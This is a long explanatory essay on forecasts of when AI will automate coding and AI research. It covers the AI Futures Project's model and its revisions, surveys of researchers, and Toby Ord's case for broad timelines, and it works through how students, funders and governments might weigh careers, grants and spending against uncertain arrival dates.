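Revenue is a check from outside the laboratory because it depends on what customers will pay for the models. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship to guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an automated coder. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September 2026, and the forecasters expect that to grow five- to sevenfold a year. If the guess is $1 trillion a year, Anthropic would get there in 18 months at sixfold growth. If it is $3 trillion, that would take 26 months. However, revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to the models' ability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

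Kokotajlo took some confidence from the agreement between the three methods, because he had guessed the inputs without working out the resulting dates. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs, so the agreement between his results is weaker evidence.

### From the model to a forecast

None of the forecasters simply adopts the model's output. Each adjusts it for whatever they think it leaves out, and their final forecasts for the automated coder in August were far apart:

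| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the three-number model's date. In the full model, AI speeds up AI research, and uplift takes less time to double as AI takes over more coding tasks.

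Lifland moves his forecast later because he expects the model to contain mistakes nobody has found. He had done the same in 2025, when the group's previous model gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly harder coding milestone and he chose 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. He also worries that training data will run short. Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He suspects that AI's judgement and reliability may improve more slowly than its technical skill, which could hold back uplift.

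The three forecasters agree fairly well about how soon an automated coder could arrive. Their 10% dates are within five months of one another, while their 90% dates are 40 years apart. A trend in recent data is most informative about the next year or two. The late dates depend on how likely each forecaster thinks the trend is to fail, which can't be determined from the data.

All of these dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, the group's supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention, but some members assumed there would be none, so the older forecasts aren't exactly comparable with the new ones. The forecasters think the new condition makes their dates more informative, but Ord considers it a common mistake to forecast what could happen instead of what will.

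A planner can adjust a forecast for a possible slowdown herself. Suppose she accepts Kokotajlo's 50% chance of arrival by November 2027, but thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to push arrival past that month. Her estimate of the chance of arrival by then is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

### Eighteen months of revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalls that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published the scenario in April 2025, 2027 was only the most likely single year, and their medians were later.

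The group then built the model it still uses, and has published medians for the automated coder since December 2025:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Over eight months, both medians moved about two years earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change mainly to coding agents, which had improved faster than the group had expected. They cited the steeper time-horizon trend and Anthropic's Claude Code, whose annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did.

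The two men's forecasts stayed a little over two years apart throughout the revisions, as the evidence moved both in the same direction. Lifland has admitted that this is somewhat concerning. If they disagree because they expect different things to happen after the data end, more of the same data won't narrow the gap.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect another year of data to narrow their range of arrival dates on average, but the range could widen if arrival starts to look later. Compute and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, so a given amount of progress would take longer and the same uncertainty would span more years.

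The November revision was larger. The forecasters moved even the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder, into 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland and colleagues had interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive version, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

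They tried several ways of repairing the forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
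| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least reliable. To get it, the forecasters ran the model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that produced a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Fewer than one run in 25 did, so the date depends on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely three months earlier. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They suspected that the model was wrong but hadn't reached firm conclusions about where.

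Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because METR largely confirmed what OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported. Tadepalli thinks people are revising too quickly. He notes that Google DeepMind recently caught up on public tests, even though its own figures for AI-assisted research look more modest than Anthropic's. That would be odd if such assistance now determined which lab leads.

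### Checking the scenario against events

The 2025 scenario included enough specific predictions for its authors to compare its pace with reality. On their scale, 100% means progress is exactly on schedule and 50% means it is half as fast. At a pace of 75%, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario would take 16 months in reality.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 65% in February. The figure depended on the averaging method: weighting categories of prediction equally gave 58–66%, while weighting individual predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July, with more data, the overall figure was about 75%, and in August the range across methods was 70–90%. Kokotajlo calculated that a steady pace of 75% would put the automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% would put it in early 2028.

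Averages like this hide large misses in both directions. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. Its least accurate numerical prediction was for a measure of how much the public cares about AI. One critic complained that the February score relied on test results and data-centre construction, while uplift, the quantity that matters most for a take-off, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The authors replied, in effect, that part of this gap existed before they wrote the scenario, because they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025.

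In August, the group judged that progress was slower than in its scenario. In November, it judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both judgments can be true because they are about different things, but a planner who had used the 75% pace to set a budget in August would have had to redo the budget by winter.

### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys avoid depending on a few people with one model. In the largest published survey, in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned thousands of researchers who had presented at leading AI conferences. The median forecast for when machines would beat people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey in 2022. The expected wait had therefore fallen from 38 years to 24.

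The wording of the question affected the answer more than the year of the survey did. The date for the full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116, but was still decades later than 2047. Sarma and colleagues add that an interviewer's framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the shift to 2047 between the two surveys, so "2047" is better read as a sign that researchers expect powerful AI within their careers than as a date to plan around.

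AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 took part, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in the same month the results were published, which would be about 28 years early. This miss shows how quickly a survey goes out of date, since the respondents answered when the first reasoning models were three months old. It doesn't show that the researchers are equally wrong about everything else, because mathematics suits AI unusually well, as a computer can often check the answer.

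### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks people should stop trying to work out whether short or long timelines are right. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord's argument, published by Forethought, has two parts. The first is that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. When he wrote, Dario Amodei thought that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre would almost certainly exist by 2030, while Ege Erdil's median date for the automation of all remote work was 2045. Anyone who adopts a narrow range around either view must assume there is almost no chance that equally capable people on the other side see the matter more clearly, but Ord points out that between equals this happens half the time.

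Most of these experts are also quite uncertain themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each published a full probability distribution for when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable choice for a planner. The leading forecasts in Epoch AI's collection from the same year were even broader, each with at least 50 years between its 10% and 90% points.

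If one forecaster gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and another gives 10%, a planner who trusts them equally should average the two and give 35%. Her range of dates is broader than either forecaster's because it has to cover the early dates of one and the late dates of the other.

Ord does not think that a broad range of dates justifies picking whichever one is most convenient. He compares a minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord also does not think that people can wait for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to last until shortly before the events happen.

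### When breadth throws evidence away

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the experts are equals. Todd's scoring of forecasts for the past 18 months gives some reason to doubt it. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the 2025 scenario was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd found that someone who had taken company leaders' six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well.

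A planner can use such a record to weight forecasters without choosing only one. Suppose she has two forecasters, and the one who expects faster progress had given a recent jump in ability a 40% chance, while the other had given it 10%. If she trusted them equally before the jump, she should now give them weights of 80% and 20%, because keeping equal weights out of modesty would ignore what she learned from the jump. With the new weights, her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2030 rises from 35% to 50%, even if neither forecaster changes their mind.

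But the record is much better evidence about some milestones than others. Nearly all the predictions Todd scored concerned tests, revenue and other things that happened within 18 months. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. A forecaster's accuracy about coding tests gives little reason to trust their predictions of how fast AI will transform hospitals or factories.

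Tadepalli makes a similar point about METR's findings. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that an AI that excels at research will quickly match top experts at everything else, because learning other work may require data available only from the outside world. METR measured progress towards automating AI research and did not study how long it would then take AI to match experts in other fields. Someone who expected that second step to take 20 years has no reason to change the estimate just because Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast.

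How broad a planner's range should be depends on the milestone. For the automated coder, several kinds of measurement now point to the next few years, and a range that gave equal weight to every decade of the century would disregard most of them. Ord's broad range is much easier to defend for transformative AI in his sense, because people who have seen the same evidence still disagree and the remaining steps have no track record. Even so, his median of 2038, which he first published before METR's report and still held in July, should move somewhat earlier unless he thinks faster AI research won't affect when transformative AI arrives.

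Some of the range's width also comes from combining forecasts of different milestones. The survey's 2047 and 2116 are dates for different milestones, so the 69 years between them don't measure how much researchers disagree. The planner should choose her milestone first, then combine only forecasts of that milestone.

### What a range of dates adds

Suppose a government agency is starting work on a safeguard that will take effect in January 2030, and wants it in place before an automated coder exists. The chance that it will be too late is 50% on Lifland's August forecast, 60% on Halstead's and just under 90% on Kokotajlo's, an average of about two in three. Any of these probabilities is high enough for the agency to look for a faster version, or a partial one that it could introduce in 2027.

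The trend can't provide that number. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than a thousandfold between August 2026 and January 2030. The agency can use this to judge how demanding its tests should be, but not whether an automated coder will exist by then. It would also need someone's estimate of how much capability is enough and how likely the trend is to break. Those estimates are often little better than guesses, but a forecast at least gives them as probabilities, which the agency can weigh against the consequences of being late.

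A full distribution also tells a planner how to change her mind if nothing happens. In the version of Kokotajlo's forecast that Ord divided by presidential term, TED-AI had a 28% chance of arriving during the current one. Suppose January 2029 comes and it hasn't arrived. The planner removes that 28% and divides the rest by the 72% that remains:

| Period | Chance as first forecast | Chance if it has not arrived by January 2029 |
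|---|---|---|
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 33% |

The November revision has replaced the original percentages, but the method works with any distribution. On this forecast, if 2027 and 2028 pass without arrival, the chance of arrival in the next four years rises to about a half. The chance of waiting more than eight further years also rises, to one in three. The planner would then have reason to put more money into slow projects while preparing for arrival during the next term.

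## Choosing research, careers and grants

A range of dates gives the chance that AI will arrive in each period. A student choosing a degree or a funder choosing grants can use it to estimate how much people will decide about AI in each period, and then estimate how far an extra year of work could influence those decisions. Multiplying the two estimates gives each period a weight. The better option is the one that does more good across all the periods, weighted this way.

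### A master's degree, weighed three ways

In tlevin's example, a master's in public policy takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes each later year of work 40% more effective. If a student mistakenly treats his median AI arrival date as a deadline, getting the degree and skipping it look equally good. When tlevin used a full distribution of arrival dates instead, getting the degree was slightly better.

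tlevin would rather date the most important decisions about AI than its arrival. People have probably made some of them already, and they will make others shortly before and after AI becomes dangerous. If humanity survives that period, it will then have to decide how to use what AI can do. tlevin therefore gives each period a share of "decision importance", using figures from Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's forecasts imply about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But he puts only 15% of decision importance before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

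The degree stops helping after 2036, when the rest of the student's CV will matter more, so the last 40% is the same whether or not he studies. If he starts work now, he scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. If he studies, he misses the first period and scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better.

For the last step, leverage, tlevin assumes that work before 2029 does three times as much good as the same work in 2029–2036, and that work after 2036 does a third as much.

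| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

With the products, starting work now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree still scores 63, so the student should skip the degree.

The answer changes at a leverage of 1.2, much lower than three. If early work is m times as effective as work in 2029–2036, starting now scores 15m + 45, which equals the degree's 63 when m is 1.2. So the student should skip the degree if he thinks early work is even 25% more effective, and he doesn't need to settle whether the true figure is two or five. The leverage of work after 2036 doesn't affect his choice.

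At threefold leverage, the degree would have to double his effectiveness to break even, since 2 × 45 is 90. If he could study part-time and keep doing half of his early work, he would lose half as much, and the break-even leverage would rise to 2.4.

All of these inputs are judgements. Greenblatt gave the importance shares in conversation, before METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026, which are a reason to raise the pre-2029 share. Moving 3 percentage points from after 2036 to before 2029 would make the two periods tie even without any difference in leverage. The leverage figures come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, which asked a slightly different question. tlevin thinks the leverage figures are quite possibly "totally wrong", but finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. tlevin is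 on leave from a master's and will probably not go back.

The result also doesn't apply to every slow investment. A master's is fairly flexible, because if nothing dramatic happens before 2029, the graduate can use it whatever the world looks like by then. Research aimed at AI that arrives in 15 years depends on guessing now what that AI will look like, and the guess may be wrong.

### Ability rises while leverage falls

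The student's calculation assumes that he would do as much good in his first year of work as in his eighth. Newcomers usually do less, which weakens the case for starting at once. At threefold leverage, the degree is the better choice if his first two years of work would be less than 40% (1.2 ÷ 3) as productive as the later ones, provided that studying prepares him for those later years as well as a junior job would.

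In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. He pictures a person's ability curving upwards while the leverage of AI work falls, and suggests aiming for the year in which the two cross. More exactly, the best year is the one in which ability multiplied by leverage is highest. These invented numbers show how that year can differ between two people who have the same forecast:

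| Year | Leverage | Student's ability | Student's effect | Official's ability | Official's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 2030 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 22 |
| 2033 | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 2036 | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | 12 | 9.6 |

If all four dates are equally likely, the student should prepare for 2033 and the official should work on whatever would help in 2027. The student's best year would move earlier only if he thought 2033 was less than five sixths as likely as 2030 (6 ÷ 7.2).

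Todd gives similar advice without the arithmetic. He says established people can focus on the possibility that companies automate AI research within a couple of years, because they have less to gain from further training. Younger people, in his view, should lean towards planning for arrival in the early 2030s. He thinks most people shouldn't plan as if nothing after the next three years matters.

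### Whether early work really has more leverage

The case for leverage is partly that if AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each of them matters more. If it arrives late, governments and many others will probably have joined in. Early arrival is also easier to prepare for, because people already know the likely companies and methods, and most of the politicians who would be in office.

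Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that it is easier to switch from short-term work to long-term work than the reverse. Someone who prepares for AI in 2028 has time to make a new plan if it hasn't arrived by 2029, but someone who prepares for 2040 may have no time to adjust if it arrives in 2028. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement or negotiating some international agreements, since nobody can rush it at the end.

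There are some reasons to plan for AI arriving later. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Anyone who thinks the current American administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI also has a reason to prepare for a later administration.

People who agree about when AI will arrive can still have good reason to focus on different dates, because the value of extra effort also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Delaney refers to a model in which the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people put in more effort. On this curve, a little extra effort raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. An optimist might give humanity a 95% chance of coming through safely if AI arrives late and 70% if it arrives early. Extra effort then achieves about 4.4 times as much in the early case (0.21 ÷ 0.0475).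 For a pessimist who gives a 30% chance if AI arrives late and 5% if it arrives early, extra effort achieves about 4.4 times as much in the late case.

Delaney finds the arguments for early work somewhat stronger and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which one gives a 30% chance of arrival. In the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord divided by presidential term, that date would be early 2029, and the median was 2030. The rule is handy for someone who wants a single date, but a single date hides the rest of the distribution. Delaney accepts that in theory people should consider the effect they would have under every arrival date, weighted by its likelihood.

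### Why researchers and funders may aim at different dates

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill object that the usual argument for early work leaves out how good the future would be if an AI takeover were prevented. They say people should consider this too, because preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good.

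One analysis compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely build transformative AI, in a world much like the present one, and progress would then be very fast. By the end of 2035, current AI would have had nearly a decade to spread through the economy, institutions would have had more practice with it, and China might be ahead. By the end of 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation would probably be slower.

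Taylor and MacAskill then separate two kinds of work:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without one

value of improving the future = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

Each of them estimated the value of the future without a takeover by guessing the chances of four things going well. They made each guess assuming that everything in the rows above it had gone well.

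| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They avoid locking in mistakes or failing to strike bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
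| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

On Taylor's numbers the future is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and on MacAskill's 54% more. They summarise this as 30–50%. A very fast transition raises the risk that a few people seize power, which counts against 2027. The growing chance that an authoritarian government leads counts against 2045. (The note gives 14% for Taylor's last total, but the four guesses multiply to 16%, which cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on those numbers from 93% to about 75%.)

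The estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Taylor's figures in three of the four rows are guesses that aren't fully explained, MacAskill is particularly unsure of the fourth row, and the two differ almost fivefold on how good the future would be. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The ratio is therefore weak evidence for any particular date. Their more general point, that the best year for reducing a risk depends partly on what would be saved, is more convincing.

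Differences between people can outweigh a 30–50% advantage. Researchers and policy specialists who already know the field can do useful work immediately, and if automation comes in 2027, hardly anyone new will have had time to train. Taylor and MacAskill think the extra reduction in takeover risk that such people can achieve in the 2027 case probably makes up for the less valuable future. Money is different because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. With more time, funders can build organisations and train people. A slower transition might also let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers that are about as able as humans and still under control.

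Suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2035, and that the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the 2035 case. A researcher can reduce the risk by 2 units in the 2027 case or 1 unit in the 2035 case, so her work is worth 2 if she aims at 2027 and 1.4 if she aims at 2035. A funder's money can reduce the risk by 1 unit in the 2027 case or 2 units in the 2035 case, so it is worth 1 or 2.8 respectively. The researcher should therefore aim at 2027 and the funder at 2035, even though they share a forecast.

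However, the funder should switch to the 2027 case once she thinks it more than 2.8 times as likely as the 2035 case. A funder who accepts the AI Futures Project's November revision and now gives the 2027 case 60% and the 2035 case 20% has passed that point.

Work on improving the future, such as preventing coups that use AI, looks most valuable if advanced AI arrives late. Taylor and MacAskill expect a later arrival to bring a higher chance of avoiding AI takeover, and an improvement is worth something only if humans keep control. If that chance is 60% for early arrival and 80% for late arrival, the same improvement is worth a third more if AI arrives late. They recommend only tentatively that this work focus on arrival in 2045, because people who care about AI safety have unusual access to the leading companies today and could lose most of it if governments or Chinese firms take the lead.

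Growth in the number of people doing this work complicates the comparison. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought. At that rate, its resources would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to more than 50 times as large in 2045. The second range is so wide that we can say little about 2045. If governments' efforts grow too, there will be less work left for the additional resources.

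### Projects that take five years

Toby Ord, whose own median for transformative AI is 2038, thinks people give up on slow projects too readily. He once assumed there was no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, the contract, writing, publication and a year or more for people to read it. In his Forethought essay, he gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

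This is before counting neglect. If quick work does more good now than it will later, the slow project has to be better by a larger margin. When q is the chance that it will be too late, and quick work has m times its ordinary value, the slow project wins only if it would be more than m ÷ (1 − q) times as good as the quick one:

| Chance of being too late | No extra leverage for quick work | Twice the leverage | Three times the leverage |
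|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as good | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Ord agrees that neglect is sometimes the larger of the two effects. In the first row, threefold leverage raises the bar far more than the one in five chance of being late does. But he also thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Someone who expects AI much sooner than he does should use a lower row of the table and will keep fewer slow projects.

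Ord's examples are encouraging. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AI would arrive too soon, but he still meets people who took up the subject after reading it. In 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to start working on AI, and many who did now hold senior posts. Todd kept building the effective altruism movement instead, and almost wishes he had taken the advice.

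These examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and they all started when AI was further off. They show how much a slow project can return, but not how many slow projects return anything.

Holly Elmore's warning against dropping good projects for worse, faster ones can hold even for work that does no good until it is finished. Suppose a researcher's project would do 10 units of good when it finishes at the end of 2030, and she gives a 55% chance that AI will arrive first. The project is still worth 4.5 units on average, even though it will probably finish too late. She should switch only if she can find quick work worth more than that, after subtracting what she would lose by switching. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* adds that personal fit can easily matter more than matching a path to the median date.

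A slow project should also suit the world in which it finishes. Ord points out that by 2035, different companies may be leading, China may make its own advanced chips and unemployment may be in double figures. He suggests being more open to ideas that would not work today and spending less time on the daily news about which company is ahead.

### Hedging without betting everything

Hedging against early arrival means preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. Betting on early arrival means leaving little or nothing for the case where AI comes late. Ord recommends hedging to governments, universities and civil society, which he thinks do too little of it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting rather than hedging, although he can't be sure without seeing everything they do.

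Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a period adds the same fixed amount of good, multiplied by the period's weight. A funder then does the most good by giving each period a share of the money equal to its share of the total weight. This is because the good done by an extra dollar is proportional to the period's weight divided by the money it already receives, so moving money between periods helps until that ratio is the same for all of them.

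The distribution that Ord divided by presidential term gives a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029, which leaves 72% for later arrival. If spending on early arrival has three times the leverage, early arrival gets a weight of 3 × 28 = 84 and late arrival keeps a weight of 72. The funder should split the budget in proportion to these weights, with 84 ÷ 156, or 54%, going to preparation for early arrival.

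| Share spent on early arrival | What it means | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | Following the probability alone | 14% |
| 54% | Hedging | None |
| 95% | Betting | 51% |

Failing to hedge does as much harm as losing 14% of her money, while betting does as much as losing half. The doubling rule is only an assumption, and it makes neglecting any period very harmful. The bet would do less harm if money stayed effective however much went to one period. But large budgets do bring diminishing returns, because the best projects get funded first and each field has only so many capable people.

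If the whole community applied the same rule to tlevin's weights, it would put 44% of its effort into work that yields results before 2029 and the other 56% into work that does so later. tlevin suspects that AI safety's actual mix may be close to this. So although these weights favor one student skipping a degree, they also imply that other people should be preparing for the 2030s.

One person can't exhaust the good opportunities in any period, so she doesn't need to split her time between preparing for early and late arrival. She also gains from getting good at something. Suppose an engineer at an AI company can do 3 units of good for early arrival or 1 for late, and a university student can do 1 for early or 3 for late. If both split their time equally, together they produce 2 units for each case, compared with 3 if each works only on the case that suits them better.

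Forethought and Delaney both suggest which kinds of work suit which dates:

| Work | Arrival dates for which it is most useful |
|---|---|
| Policy work inside AI companies | Within a few years |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Within a few years |
| American government policy | Almost any |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | 2035 or later |
| Outreach to school and university students | 2035 or later |
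| Backing candidates for state or junior national office | 2035 or later |

Ord told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that whether to build advanced AI in Europe also depends on when it will arrive. If it is two years away, Europe has no time to build an alternative to the American companies. If it is ten years away, building one could be the most important thing to work on. Ord doesn't object to people choosing one horizon, but he does object to treating it as certain and to everybody making the same bet.

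Others doubt that the community is overprepared for early arrival. Many people study problems such as the concentration of power or the treatment of AI systems, but much of this research assumes there will be years to act on it. Hardly any of it explains how those problems would be solved in time if AI arrives in 2028. On this view, how a project is labelled matters less than when people could use its results.

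The leverage gained by preparing for early arrival also shrinks as more people do it. Part of the threefold figure comes from how few people are preparing now. If thousands of students skip their degrees because of that figure, the work will be much less neglected by the time the last of them start. Anyone choosing a career should therefore look at where people will still be needed after others have made their choices, though this is harder to find out than a median arrival date.

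### Spending money now or later

Funders can wait to act, an option most workers lack. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. Investments in AI could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and donors could pay AI systems to do the work instead of struggling to hire people fast enough. They don't treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline for giving. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worries that it fails altogether if learning to give well on a large scale takes years of experience.

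MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, puts the share at 30–50%. Many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so if AI shares rise sharply, their donations will grow along with the large donor's. In Carol N's example, $1 billion given this year might be half of all the philanthropic money in the field. If the donor waits for it to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion will equal only 1% of their $1 trillion.

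If influence depends on a donor's share of the total, a fall from half to 1% makes waiting worthwhile only if the whole field's giving in that later year does more than 50 times as much good as this year's. This might be true of a year in which people settle the long-term future, but it is a demanding condition. The $100 billion is also an assumption, and the fall would be smaller if much of that money never arrived. Carol N writes for Manifund, which distributes donations and so has an interest in people giving sooner.

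The disagreement stems from the two kinds of work that Taylor and MacAskill distinguish. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks money saved for later will do far less good, because by then humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N replies that MacAskill expects survivable futures to differ enormously in value. A donor who agrees with MacAskill has more reason to wait, since she mainly wants to influence which of those futures people choose, while one who mainly wants to prevent a takeover has to spend before it could happen.

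In an older toy model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best policy is to spend 5% of the available money a year if AI is about a decade away. At that rate, a donor who began in August 2026 would have spent about 16% by the end of 2029, which falls between the two proposals. If the median forecast for AI is 100 years away, the best policy is to spend nothing for the first 50. The model assumes that money produces research immediately, but in practice there is a delay.

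That delay is the best argument for giving earlier than the model suggests. New organisations need time to hire people, find out what works and earn trust, and more money later can't replace that time. Some physical preparations also take time. One of Carol N's readers wants researchers to grow crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and build pilot factories well before AGI, because the risk of war or a pandemic may rise as it approaches. Donors who waited for a better AI forecast have also missed a political opportunity. *We need unhobbled donors* urged people to give before the American midterm elections of November 2026, arguing that the campaigns of 2026 would shape those of 2028.

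Coefficient Giving is spending quickly while hedging on when transformative AI will arrive. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. The other AI teams are organized by subject and spread their grants across possible arrival dates. The head of this grantmaking expects most of the work to be worth doing even if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive.

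Coefficient Giving says its main limit is now staff time rather than money, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. This fits Forethought's warning that funders would struggle to use very large sums quickly, although $1 billion a year is still far below the tens of billions that Taylor and MacAskill had in mind. Someone who could investigate grants might therefore do more to prepare for early arrival by helping to spend existing money than by earning more to give away.

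## Choosing public policy and company plans

If a government misjudges when AI will arrive, the resulting policy binds everyone and may take years to change, whereas a funder who makes the same mistake wastes some of her own money. A government also acts for people who disagree about the odds, so officials often can't start by choosing a probability, as a funder can.

### Testing plans without an agreed forecast

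Robust decision making is designed for this situation, called "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely various futures are or how their actions would change the results. Lempert and Popper began developing the method at the research organisation RAND in the early 1990s, while working on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies.

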